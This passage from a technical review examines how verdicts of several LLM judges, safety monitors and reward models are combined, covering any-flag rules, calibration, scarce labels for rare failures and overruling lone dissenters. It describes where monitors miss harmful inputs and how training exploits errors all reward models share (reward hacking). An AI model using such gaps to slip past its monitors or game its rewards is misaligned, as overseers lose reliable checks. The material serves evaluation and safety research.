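The any-flag rule withdrew 26 verdicts, 15 wrong and 11 correct. It removed 13 of the 28 missed conflicts. The remaining 15 match the 14 on which the judges were unanimous plus the one with an incomplete vote.

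This trade-off looks reasonable only because conflicting claims were so common in the test. The rule fixed 8.7% of the conflicting claims and withdrew correct verdicts on 11% of the one-sided ones. At the same rates, if only 1% of 10,000 claims were conflicting, it would fix about nine errors and withdraw nearly 1,100 correct verdicts, or about 125 for each error fixed.

Outvoted warnings also appeared in a second test of 100 artificial conflicts, each made by joining a sentence that supports a claim with one that refutes it. In 22 cases, two judges took a side while the third reported a conflict. All three took a side in only 13 cases. Some of these conflicts are debatable because the sentences come from Wikipedia before and after an edit, and the later version may be right.

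The labels in the main test are uncertain too. Xu had two people independently review 20 of the claims, and there was no claim that both considered conflicting. Some of the outvoted judges may therefore have been wrong.

### Warnings that never reach the vote

A judge can also notice a problem and leave it out of its verdict. Xu tested four newer models separately on the same claims. GPT-5.6 Terra gave a one-sided verdict on 44 of the 150 conflicting claims, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 45. Xu then asked each model, in a new conversation, whether the evidence contained both material support for the claim and material refutation of it. The model had to quote a passage for each side.

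GPT-5.6 Terra now recognized the conflict in 29 of its 44 errors, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On claims where they had correctly taken a side, they reported support for both sides only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively, so they were not simply answering yes to everything. The other two models failed a check on whether the question worked for them, so their results are inconclusive.

A unanimous panel may therefore contain judges that would have reported the problem if someone had asked about it directly. No rule for combining verdicts can recover such a warning, because none of the verdicts contain it. However, the follow-up question drew the models' attention to the conflict, so the test does not prove they had noticed it when they first answered.

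Asking judges to list the evidence on each side before deciding brought out some of these warnings. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it prevented 17 wrong one-sided verdicts but created 11 false reports of conflict among the 100 one-sided claims. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, it prevented 14 wrong one-sided verdicts with no net increase in false reports.

The wording of the original prompt mattered more. All the results above come from a prompt that explained in detail when to report a conflict and gave three examples. With a prompt that only named the four possible verdicts, GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims rose from 29% to 63%. The paper contradicts itself on whether the detailed prompt also produced more false reports of conflict, so part of that prompt's benefit may come from a lower threshold for reporting conflict.

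### Any-flag rules for monitors

Developers often use the any-flag rule for monitors. It preserves every minority warning, but also every false alarm.

Let φ₁ to φₖ be the false positive rates of k monitors. The combined alarm goes off on every sound item that any monitor flags, so its false positive rate is at least the largest of the separate rates. It cannot exceed their sum, because an item that two monitors flag counts only once. This upper limit is called the union bound. In symbols,

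max φᵢ ≤ φ ≤ φ₁ + … + φₖ.

If the monitors' false alarms are independent, the combined rate is 1 − (1 − φ₁) … (1 − φₖ). For two monitors with rates of 5%, this is 9.75%. Without assuming independence, the combined rate can be anywhere from 5% to 10%, or 495 to 990 false alarms for the system with 9,900 sound outputs.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an any-flag rule on 49 harmful inputs that a safety classifier had passed as safe. Each additional monitor compared its score with the classifier's and raised an alarm if the two differed by an unusual amount. The best single monitor caught 46 of the inputs. The best pair caught 48, and adding a third monitor did not increase that number.

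The pair's two extra detections are weak evidence that two monitors are better than one. Leong set each monitor's threshold so that about 5% of ordinary inputs would exceed it, and did not tighten the thresholds for the pair. The pair may therefore have raised up to twice as many false alarms as the single monitor, and a looser threshold on the best monitor might have caught the same two inputs. Leong also picked the best pair and measured its performance on the same 49 inputs.

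A developer can keep the combined false-alarm rate within a limit α by allowing each of k monitors a rate of α/k. With a limit of 5%, that is 2.5% each for two monitors and about 1.7% each for three. The limit holds however much the false alarms overlap, but if the monitors tend to raise them on the same items, the thresholds will be stricter than necessary.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot monitor whose two parts look for different things. One estimates from the current camera image whether the robot is failing. The other predicts the result of the robot's next planned movements and estimates the risk of failure from that. Each part has its own threshold, fitted to successful runs, and crossing either one sets off the alarm.

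The table shows simulation results for four models that control robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. Time to alarm is the share of a failed run that passes before the first alarm, counting a missed failure as 100%.

| Control model | Balanced accuracy: image | Prediction | Either | Time to alarm: image | Prediction | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
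| OpenVLA | 74.4% | 76.4% | 77.0% | 45.0% | 40.6% | 32.6% |
| π0 | 83.8% | 83.1% | 86.5% | 46.6% | 46.1% | 39.5% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 79.2% | 78.5% | 35.6% | 34.2% | 30.6% |
| Fast-WAM | 75.2% | 76.1% | 77.9% | 67.5% | 64.2% | 59.2% |

The earlier alarms follow from the rule itself, which raises an alarm as soon as either part does. Balanced accuracy is more informative because false alarms reduce it. Compared with the better of the two parts, it rose in three of the four cases, by up to 2.7 percentage points, and fell by one point in the fourth. Where it rose, the any-flag rule increased recall by more percentage points than it increased the false positive rate. Loosening one part's threshold might have done the same, but Liu and colleagues did not compare the rules at equal false positive rates.

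### How much of the gain is a looser threshold?

A rough calculation can separate the two effects for the four-judge veto. A single judge at the upper end of the usual range in Jain and colleagues' study would have a recall of 25% and a false positive rate of 4%. Sending a random 4% of the comments to Gemini 2.5 Pro instead would raise the false positive rate to 4.5%, the same as the veto's. Gemini was the strictest judge, with a recall of 53.5% and a false positive rate of 16.2%. The mixture would have a recall of about 26%, compared with 31% for the veto.

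Combining the judges therefore seems to add about five percentage points of recall, or roughly 20 of the 453 failures. This is an estimate because the 25% and 4% are limits that hold for most of the judges, not the measured rates of one judge. The veto's 12-point lead over the majority vote is less useful, since the majority vote also rejects fewer sound comments.

A developer who can accept more false alarms might do better with Gemini 2.5 Pro alone than with a lower quorum. Compared with the four-judge veto, Gemini would catch about 100 more failures and raise about 650 more false alarms, or about six for each extra failure caught. Lowering the quorum to one could add up to 11 false alarms for each extra failure caught.

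In Xu's test, the dissenting judge's warning identified wrong verdicts about as well as low panel confidence did. The any-flag rule withdrew 26 verdicts and the confidence threshold withdrew 31, and in both cases 58% of the withdrawn verdicts were wrong. Both rules did much better than chance, since only 31% of the panel's one-sided verdicts were wrong overall. But requiring more confidence from the panel would have avoided 12 missed conflicts, nearly as many as the 13 avoided by the any-flag rule, without giving any judge a veto.

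*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compared seven safety monitors and their combinations at the same false positive rate of 1%. Flagging whenever either of two monitors flagged never beat the best single monitor, and averaging two monitors' scores beat it for only one of the 21 pairs.

As in the earlier comparison of rules at equal false positive rates, a pair of monitors that raises an alarm when either one flags needs stricter thresholds to stay within the false positive limit. The pair catches more failures than the first monitor alone only if the second monitor adds more detections than the first loses by using a stricter threshold. This is unlikely when the second monitor is much weaker or tends to miss the same failures.

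## Does recalibrating on labelled cases remove the trade-off?

With unlimited labelled cases, a developer could recalibrate a panel so that adding a judge never worsened its probabilities or made it miss more failures. This holds for the best possible combination of the judges' reports, but not for a recalibrated mean of those reports. When failures are rare, even several hundred labelled cases include too few failures for the developer to get close to the best combination.

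### Why an extra judge cannot hurt the ideal combination

Let η be the true probability of failure given the current panel's reports, and η′ the true probability given those reports and one more judge's. Then

E[(Y − η)²] = E[(Y − η′)²] + E[(η′ − η)²].

To prove this, we can write Y − η as (Y − η′) + (η′ − η) and square it. Given all the reports, η′ − η is fixed and Y − η′ averages zero, so the cross term also averages zero. The remaining term, (η′ − η)², cannot be negative, so the extra judge never raises the expected Brier score. For the log score, the improvement is the information the new report adds about the outcome, which also cannot be negative. Li states the result for judges that err independently, but the proof does not need that assumption.

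Adding a judge also cannot lower the best recall achievable at a given false positive rate, because a developer can always ignore the new judge and keep the old alarm rule.

The mean gives every judge's vote the same weight, even if the judge is uninformative. If one judge has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%, and two others flag outputs by tossing a coin, the ideal combination still catches 60% of failures at a 5% false positive rate. The mean of the three votes depends only on the number of flags, and at the same false positive rate it catches 21%. With a base rate of 1%, the perfectly recalibrated mean has a Brier score of 0.0097, compared with 0.0093 for the first judge alone and 0.0099 for always answering 1%. More labels would not help, because the mean does not show which judge raised the flag.

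### A test with up to 174 judges

Li tested whether the guarantee survives when a developer has to estimate the judges' reliability. The judges chose the better of two responses in four public benchmarks. Many of them were reward models, which developers train to score responses. Li compared the full panel with the judges that had been most accurate on the labelled cases, and treated both panels in the same way:

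1. A judge with c right and w wrong answers on the labelled cases gets a weight of ln((c + 1) / (w + 1)), and the weighted votes are added up as log-odds.
2. Platt scaling corrects the result.
3. Beta calibration corrects it again, with a penalty for large changes.

Li fitted these steps on a random half of the pairs and tested them on the other half, repeating this 100 times.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Judges | Log score, best five | Log score, all judges |
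|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

Without beta calibration, selecting the best judges worked better than using the full panel. On JudgeBench, the best five had a log score of 0.589 and an accuracy of 79.3%, compared with 1.224 and 73.9% for the full panel. Beta calibration reversed this on all four benchmarks, so that the full panel beat the best five. The full panel also beat a panel with one judge from each model family (0.0157 against 0.0185 on JudgeBench) and several more complex selection methods. The best ten judges did slightly better than the full panel on LLMBar, where two of the judges that the full panel adds were right less than half the time.

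### Why the losses are suspiciously low

A log score of 0.006 means that the panel typically gave the right answer a probability of 99.4%. These benchmarks are harder than that score suggests. On JudgeBench, the majority vote was right on only 70.4% of the pairs, yet beta calibration of the share of votes raised accuracy to 100%.

Recalibration should not be able to achieve perfect accuracy. Its only input for each pair is the share of judges that voted for a given answer, and it largely preserves the order of those shares. If either answer could be right, some pairs with a 40% share would have one correct answer and some the other, and no function of the share could tell them apart. If every pair has the same label, however, the function can achieve perfect accuracy by learning to always give that label.

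Other results in the paper support the same conclusion. After beta calibration, the full panel's probabilities were all above 80% on the three benchmarks Li plotted. Two methods more flexible than beta calibration scored 0.001 on every benchmark where Li tried them. Always answering 99.9%, the highest probability Li allowed, would give the same score. Li attributes these scores to the methods memorizing the labelled half, but memorized answers would not help on the other half.

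The most likely explanation is that the data recorded each vote as right or wrong instead of as a choice between the first and second response, so the correct label would be "right" for every pair. In that case, the gap between 0.013 and 0.006 mostly reflects how quickly the penalized correction approached 100%, with little contribution from any information the extra judges added. Li did not report recall on a rare class, and with only one class there would have been no failures to catch.

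The results for different numbers of labels have the same problem. On RewardBench, the full panel reached a log score of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the best five judges needed more than 300. On JudgeBench, the full panel's score fell from 0.567 with 20 labels to 0.018 with 30. Li explains the drop by saying that about 30 labels are enough to fit the three parameters of beta calibration. But with 20 labels, beta calibration and a simpler method, temperature scaling, had identical scores on all four benchmarks, so the software may have used temperature scaling until it had enough labels. These results do not show that 30 labels are enough to calibrate a panel for rare failures.

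### The recalibrated mean against fitted weights

Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) ran a better test in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*. They included every pair of responses in both orders, so each answer was right exactly half the time. Their seven judges were six small open models and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The table gives Brier scores on held-out pairs for rules that were each fitted on 300 to 800 labels.

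| Rule | RewardBench | LLMBar | Arena100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Best single judge | 0.032 | 0.219 | 0.234 |
| Mean of seven, recalibrated | 0.022 | 0.245 | 0.231 |
| Fitted weight for each judge | 0.021 | 0.181 | 0.228 |
| Separate probability for every pattern of answers | 0.028 | 0.211 | 0.245 |

On LLMBar, the recalibrated mean was barely better than always answering 50%, and worse than the best single judge. Fitting weights to the same seven judges lowered the score to 0.181, so the plain mean had lost useful information. On the other two benchmarks, the recalibrated mean scored almost as well as the fitted weights. Recalibrating the mean can therefore be enough, but only if the judges are similar enough for equal weights to work.

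The rule in the last row is the most direct attempt to reach the ideal combination. It uses counts of how often each pattern of seven answers occurs with each outcome, so it could represent any dependence between the judges. With three possible answers per judge, there are 2,187 patterns. Many appear once or never in a few hundred labelled cases, so the estimates for them are poor. On Arena100K this rule did worse than a single judge, although the ideal combination of seven judges cannot do worse than one. It also did worse than a single judge on SummEval, a set of summaries graded for coherence, with a squared error of 0.059 against the single judge's 0.045.

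Zhu and colleagues show that the error of such a table grows roughly in proportion to the number of patterns divided by the number of labels. A weighted sum of seven judges has only eight parameters to fit. The simpler rules had a lower average error in 16 of 20 comparisons across four datasets and different numbers of labels, and the difference was statistically clear in 11.

The full table performed best when the researchers constructed a problem whose outcome depended on the combination of six judges' answers, much like the earlier example of two experts who each see one of two random bits. As the number of labels grew, the table's error fell from 0.224 to 0.061. With 16 labels, 77% of the test cases had patterns that were missing from the labelled data, and with 512 labels none did. Detecting real failures that depend on such combinations would take at least as many labels, and probably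 far more if the failures were rare.

These benchmarks were balanced, and the study did not measure recall at a fixed false positive rate. Its results are good evidence about how to fit a panel's probabilities, but only indirect evidence about rare failures.

### Calibrating each judge before pooling

Calibrating each judge separately can improve recall by changing how the panel ranks outputs. Suppose judge A gives a 60% probability of failure to 200 outputs, 10 of which are failures. Judge B gives 10% to 20 other outputs, 10 of which are failures. Each judge gives nearly 0% to everything else. The panel's mean is 30% for A's warnings and 5% for B's, so a team with time to inspect 20 outputs would choose only from A's and find about one failure.

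Calibrating each judge first changes A's 60% to 5% and B's 10% to 50%. The means become 2.5% and 25%, so the team inspects B's warnings and finds 10 failures. Recalibrating only the mean could not have done this, because an increasing function would still rank A's warnings above B's. The new means are still too low, as averages of calibrated judges tend to be, so recalibrating again after pooling is also useful.

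Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, show that a standard way of ranking responses has the same weakness as averaging first. In the Bradley–Terry model, each response i has a quality sᵢ, and the probability that it beats response j is σ(sᵢ − sⱼ). Let pᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ be the probability that judge k gives for this. The best-fitting qualities satisfy, for every response i,

Σₖ Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ − σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)) = 0.

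The model uses only the sum of the judges' probabilities, so fitting it to all the judges gives the same result as averaging their probabilities first. It therefore treats all the judges as sharing one calibration. Qian and colleagues replace σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) with σ((sᵢ − sⱼ) / σₖ), where σₖ is a scale for judge k. A given difference in quality changes the log-odds half as much for a judge with a scale of 2 as for a judge with a scale of 1. Their method, BT-σ, learns the scales and the qualities together, without human labels.

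They tested eight small open models on summaries and dialogue responses and measured the rank correlation with human scores. The figures are averages over four aspects of quality.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Bradley–Terry, shared scale | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Bradley–Terry, judges first calibrated on human labels | 0.50 | 0.58 |
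| BT-σ | 0.51 | 0.60 |

Most of the gain came from using a ranking model at all. Separate scales added only about 0.01, although the benefit could be larger for a panel whose judges differ more. The test measured rankings of ordinary responses and did not directly measure recall.

BT-σ gives more influence to judges whose preferences are consistent, for example those that rarely prefer A to B and B to C but also C to A. Consistent judges can still be wrong, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that, without labels, the method cannot distinguish a consistently biased majority from a correct minority. Shin and Sala prove a general version of this limit. In their model, scores depend on quality and on an irrelevant feature such as length, and the two cannot be told apart from scores alone, however many are collected.

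One method uses a model to change the length or formatting of responses while aiming to keep their quality the same. If a judge's scores change, they depend on the wrong feature, and the method gives that judge less influence. With 20 small judges on RewardBench 2, this raised accuracy to 65.8%, from 59.6% for the plain average. The method can correct only biases that someone thought to test for, and the researchers still used labelled data to choose the rewrites and settings.

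### Five failures in 500 labels

At a base rate of 1%, a random sample of 500 labelled outputs contains five failures on average, and about 90% of such samples contain between two and eight. If a panel catches three of five failures, its estimated recall is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%, so the developer cannot tell whether the panel misses most failures or very few.

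A developer needs about 92 labelled failures to estimate a recall of 60% to within 10 percentage points. Finding them by random sampling would take about 9,200 labels. Fitting a separate weight for every judge is even harder, because the best weights depend on each judge's recall.

The panel's probabilities are just as uncertain near the threshold for raising an alarm. In the earlier example of five independent judges, an output with two flags has a 10% probability of failure. Only about 12 of 500 random outputs would have two flags, and perhaps one of those would be a failure. One failure in 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.2% and 38%. A recalibration curve fitted to this sample would look smooth, but near the threshold it would depend on one failure.

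Unanimous approval is also hard to check. About 383 of the 500 outputs would have no flags. Even if none of these were failures, the true failure rate among unflagged outputs could be as high as 0.8%. The sample therefore could not show whether the judges are independent, in which case an unflagged output has a 0.01% risk of being a failure, or all miss the same 40 failures, in which case the risk is 0.52%. Showing that the risk is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 unflagged outputs with no failures.

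### Labelling the suspicious outputs first

A developer can find more failures by labelling outputs that the judges flagged. Suppose the five independent judges review 10,000 outputs, and the developer labels all 315 outputs with at least two flags and a random 185 of the other 9,685. The 500 labels then include about 91 failures instead of five.

The developer then has to correct for the uneven sampling. Each of the 315 outputs counts once, and each of the 185 counts 52 times, because it represents 52 outputs. These weights stop the extra failures from biasing a calibration curve. The estimate for outputs with two flags also becomes much more precise, since it uses 235 labels instead of 12.

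Labelling outputs the judges already suspect is a good way to learn what their warnings mean, but it does much less for estimating recall. In this example, a quorum of two catches 91% of the failures, and the remaining nine are among the 9,685 outputs with one flag or none. About 85% of such samples would contain none of these nine, so the quorum would appear to catch every failure. If the sample contained one, it would count as 52 missed failures, and the estimated recall would drop to 64%.

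Developers can also collect known failures separately, from past incidents, user complaints or deliberate tests. With 250 of them, an estimated recall of 60% has a margin of error of six percentage points. A calibration curve fitted to equal numbers of failures and sound outputs assumes a base rate of 50%, but this is simple to correct if the collected failures resemble those the system produces. For a system with a base rate of 1%, the developer subtracts ln 99, or 4.60, from every log-odds, which turns a probability of 90% into 8.3%.

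The weakness of this approach is that the collected failures may not be representative. Failures that somebody noticed are probably easier to detect than those nobody noticed, and artificial failures may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. Reweighting can correct for how often a kind of failure appears in the sample, but not for kinds that are missing from it.

### When the base rate changes

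If failures become more common but look the same as before, the panel's recall and false positive rate stay the same at a fixed threshold, but its probabilities become too low. When the base rate rises from 1% to 3%, the odds of failure roughly triple for every pattern of reports, so a probability of 10% should become 25%. Adding 1.12 to every log-odds makes this correction without changing the order of the items. A change in the failures themselves is more serious, because if the new failures no longer raise the judges' scores, adjusting the base rate will not help the panel find them.

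Operators may not be able to tell which change has occurred in a running system. Leong notes that labels for safety classifiers usually do not arrive in real time, so a loss of accuracy can go unnoticed for days or weeks. Leong tested a detector that compares recent scores with earlier ones. For 86.8% of artificial shifts, it detected the shift and raised no alarm on a matching stream that had not shifted. The average delay was about 40 inputs. These shifts mostly replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones. The detector responds to any change in the scores, including one caused by a harmless change in what users ask about. On more varied traffic, its false alarms became 5.4 times as common until Leong adjusted it.

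A standard remedy is to give more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new inputs. Leong found that this silently stopped working for three of the four classifiers. The software estimated the weights by training a model to distinguish old inputs from new ones. That model separated them perfectly, so every old case got the same minimum weight and the reweighting had no effect. Simplifying the numerical representation of the inputs helped on the only kind of shift where Leong tested it. A developer who relies on reweighting should check that the weights vary, and should also label some of the new outputs.

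### Counting failures and catching them

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula given earlier for the feedback judges, b = (a − f) / (r − f), to estimate how many failures a system produces. The paper traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and adds methods for calculating the uncertainty of the estimate and choosing which cases to label.

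In a poster on the same work, Lee and colleagues compare five ways of estimating the failure rate when it differs between the labelled sample and the new outputs. The table applies them to a judge with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%. Failures make up 10% of the labelled sample but 1% of the new outputs.

| Method | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| Share of new outputs that the judge flags | 5.55% |
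| Failure rate in the labelled sample | 10% |
| Share flagged, plus the average difference between human and judge labels in the sample | 5.05% |
| Failure rates of flagged and unflagged outputs in the sample, applied to the new outputs | 7.4% |
| Correction for recall and false positive rate | 1.0% |

The third method is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* presents as the main alternative to correcting for error rates. The fourth gives the same result as recalibrating the judge and averaging its probabilities, so a recalibrated panel would be wrong in the same way. Only the last method gives the right estimate here, because it relies only on the judge's error rates, which this example holds constant. If the false positive rate rose from 5% to 6% and the correction still used 5%, the estimate would be 2.8%, nearly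 three times the true rate.

The uncertainty in the error rates matters too. With many unlabelled outputs, m_F labelled failures and m_S labelled sound outputs, the variance of the estimate is approximately

(b² r(1 − r) / m_F + (1 − b)² f(1 − f) / m_S) / (r − f)².

At a base rate of 1%, the factor b² is 0.0001, so nearly all the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the false positive rate rather than from recall. A developer who wants to count rare failures should therefore mostly label sound outputs. Measuring recall still requires labelled failures.

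For this judge, labelling 250 sound outputs and 250 failures gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, far too large for estimating a failure rate of 1%. Using 490 sound outputs and 10 failures reduces it to 1.8 points. Labelling 500 random outputs and ignoring the judge gives 0.44 points. The judge would need a false positive rate of about 0.3% before it improved on human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of people's preferences between responses, where none of the judges they evaluated was accurate enough to beat human evaluation alone with the same number of labels. *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to estimate failure rates when human labels are expensive and judges are biased.

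The quorum that gives the most precise estimate of the failure rate may miss more failures than another quorum. The majority vote of the five independent judges has a false positive rate of about 0.1%. With 470 labelled sound outputs and 30 labelled failures, its corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.26 points, lower than with human labels alone. Flagging at two votes raises the standard error to 0.76 points because it produces more false alarms. But the majority vote misses 32 of the 100 failures, while the two-vote quorum misses nine, and the correction cannot identify the missed failures.

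## Should a lone dissenting judge be overruled, obeyed or investigated?

When one judge flags a failure and the others do not, a developer can overrule the warning, obey it or investigate it. It is right to overrule the warning if the lone judge has malfunctioned and to obey it if that judge has detected something the others missed. Investigating avoids guessing which has happened, but it takes more work and succeeds only if it finds evidence the panel lacked.

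### Overruling: the outlier as a broken judge

To justify the median and other rules that resist outliers, Acharya and colleagues use a contamination model. Judge i works normally with probability 1 − αᵢ, and its scores then average out at the true score y. With probability αᵢ it malfunctions and gives scores with some other average, μᵢ. The average error of the panel's mean is then

(1/n) Σ αᵢ(μᵢ − y).

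Suppose three judges score responses from 0 to 4. One of them returns a malformed answer 10% of the time, and the software records it as a zero. For a response that deserves a 3, each recorded zero lowers the panel's mean by one point, which makes the mean 0.1 too low on average.

Acharya and colleagues prove that one unreliable judge can bias the mean without limit, however large the panel. In their proof, the bad score grows in proportion to the number of judges, which cancels the benefit of adding more. This requires scores far outside the scale. If the software rejects scores outside 0 to 4, one judge among n can move the mean by at most 4/n. If the judges give probabilities, the limit is 1/n.

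RoPoLL replaces the mean of the judges' scores with the geometric median. Each judge's scores for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness define a point, and the geometric median is the location with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. If each judge gives only one score, this is the ordinary median. The method tolerates malfunctions in fewer than half of the judges, so a panel of three can have one malfunctioning judge.

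Acharya and colleagues tested three-judge panels drawn from 13 open models, replacing a share of the individual scores with bad ones. The advantage over the mean depended heavily on the kind of bad score:

- When they set each quality at random to the lowest or highest score in 30% of cases, RoPoLL had a typical error of 1.18 for one panel on a 0-to-4 scale, compared with about 1.45 for the mean.
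- When the bad scores were all zeros or mirror images of the true scores, the two rules stayed within about 0.3 points of each other.
- When the bad scores could be far off the scale and affected 40% of cases, the error was about 9.2 for RoPoLL and 4,951 for the mean.
- With no bad scores added, RoPoLL was up to 6.4% worse than the mean.

The third result is less impressive than it looks, because scores with an error of 9.2 are useless on a 0-to-4 scale. Limiting every score to the allowed range would have given a smaller error with either rule.

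All of these malfunctions were artificial. Real malformed answers made up 0.6% of answers on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, and software can usually recognize them. A developer can therefore get much of the protection by excluding these answers instead of recording them as zeros.

### When the outlier is right

Suppose three judges score a response for safety and helpfulness. Two give it 4 for both, and the third gives it 0 for safety and 4 for helpfulness. The geometric median is 4 for both scores, the same as if the third judge had agreed. The mean safety score is 2.7, so a reader can at least see that something is wrong.

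The contamination model assumes that judges are right on average when they work normally. That assumption fails if only one of three judges can recognize the fault, because the other two are wrong even though they are working normally. The scores look the same as they would if the third judge had malfunctioned.

The likelihood of each explanation depends on how often the judge malfunctions and how often it alone notices a fault. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, and one judge gives very low scores to ten failures that the other judges miss and, by mistake, to 20 sound outputs. If 3.4% of its answers are malformed and the software records them as zeros, that adds about 340 very low scores. A lone very low score from this judge then marks a real failure about 3% of the time. If the software leaves out malformed answers, the figure rises to 10 in 30, or 33%. The developer might reasonably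 overrule this judge before fixing the software but not afterwards.

Some training methods discard the cases on which judges disagree. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of panels that grade outputs against written criteria, tests such a filter. Its ethics statement warns that the filter could remove cases in which one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the others miss. The model being trained would then not learn from that judge's finding, although discarding the case does not amount to approving it.

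### Obeying: the lowest score wins

Researchers have studied the opposite policy mostly with reward models. A language model trained on their scores learns to produce outputs that score highly, and it may do this by exploiting the reward models' errors, a problem called reward hacking. The worst-case rule guards against it by using the lowest score in the panel. It is the counterpart of the any-flag rule, since one judge's low score is enough to make an output unattractive. (The four-judge veto in the previous test of programming feedback was a milder version of the same policy.)

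In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared this rule with the mean and with the mean minus a multiple of the scores' variance. They trained five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They treated a larger reward model's scores as the truth, using them both to label the training data and to measure the final quality. In some experiments, they made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between people.

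In one test, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question and the panel chose the best. With the noisy labels, quality eventually fell as the number of answers grew if the panel chose by the mean score. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty prevented this. When Coste and colleagues trained the language model by reinforcement learning instead, these two rules reduced the problem but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

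*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), which used preferences from real people, was less favourable to the worst-case rule. The rule generally did worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation, though the differences were small. Averaging helped more when the reward models had been pretrained separately. For summaries chosen by the mean of five large reward models, the win rate against the original model was 90% with separate pretraining and 87.3% with shared pretraining, compared with an average of 85.3% for single reward models.

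The two studies defined the truth differently, which could explain part of their disagreement. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the same model supplied the labels and measured quality, so any bias it had counted as correct. With human preferences, the whole panel can more easily learn the same error from its training data.

### Rules between the mean and the minimum

More recent theory treats the choice between the mean and the minimum as a matter of degree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both from one formula. If the reward models give scores r₁ to rₙ, the combined score is

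r̃ = −β ln( (e^(−r₁/β) + … + e^(−rₙ/β)) / n ).

The constant β controls how much weight the low scores get. The result approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β nears zero. If four reward models give a score of 3 and a fifth gives −2, the mean is 2 and the minimum is −2. The formula gives 1.78 for β = 10, −0.42 for β = 1 and −1.84 for β = 0.1.

This formula is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, and exactly that if the scores follow a bell curve. Hahami and colleagues recommend the approximation for small panels, but it can give odd results when one judge dissents. The variance of these five scores is 4, so with β = 1 the approximation gives 0. If the fifth model gives 8 instead of −2, the variance is again 4 and the mean is 4, so the approximation gives 2. The fifth judge's high score has pulled the combined score below the 3 that the other four agreed on.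 The full formula gives 3.22, because only unusually low scores affect it strongly.

The approximation therefore penalizes an output for any disagreement among the judges, whereas the full formula penalizes it mainly for warnings. The difference could matter to a developer who wants a lone safety warning to count without penalizing outputs that one judge particularly likes.

Newer training methods still use the worst-case rule. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies it to a method that trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model.

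There is little recent evidence that obeying the lowest score works better than averaging. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems. Five reward models scored the answers, and the study compared rules for using those scores to choose one answer per problem. Of the 120 problems reserved for testing, about 44 had at least one correct answer among the 32.

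| Rule | Problems with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |

The difference between 12 and 13 is far too small to favour either rule. Five reward models did better than one by an average of 2.8 percentage points across all possible panels, but every rule still missed more than two thirds of the problems it could have got right.

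### Why training finds the panel's shared blind spots

Like the mean, the minimum does not protect against an error that every judge makes. Such errors are more dangerous in training than in monitoring because training favors high-scoring responses. Suppose that one response in 1,000 exploits a shared error and outscores every honest response. A monitor that checks one random response per question would see an exploit 0.1% of the time. If the panel picks the best of 32 responses, it chooses an exploit 3% of the time. This rises to 63% with 1,000 responses and almost 100% with the 12,500 that Coste and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring responses more common.

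Afrin and Shihab put a limit on the damage. They treat the panel's mean score as the true quality plus an error with variance v. Leaving aside any error that is the same for every response to a question, the expected overstatement of the best-scoring response among K is at most

√(2v ln K),

provided that the errors have no heavier tails than a bell curve. If each of n judges has a shared error with variance s and an independent error with variance u, then v = s + u/n. Suppose that s is 0.25 and u is 0.75. With 32 responses, the limit is 2.6 for a single judge, 1.7 for five and 1.3 for any very large panel. Adding judges removes the independent errors but can only halve the limit in this example.

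The judges' disagreement does not reveal the shared error either, because the expected size of the disagreement, u(n − 1)/n, does not contain s. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no other use of the scores would help. Adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged, so only outside evidence can reveal the shared error.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that all the reward models in a panel sometimes wrongly favoured the same changes in a language model's output, so there was no dissenting judge to obey. The share of an assistant's answers that contained lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50% after training, and summaries became twice as long. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, the language model learned to write short summaries that left out numbers.

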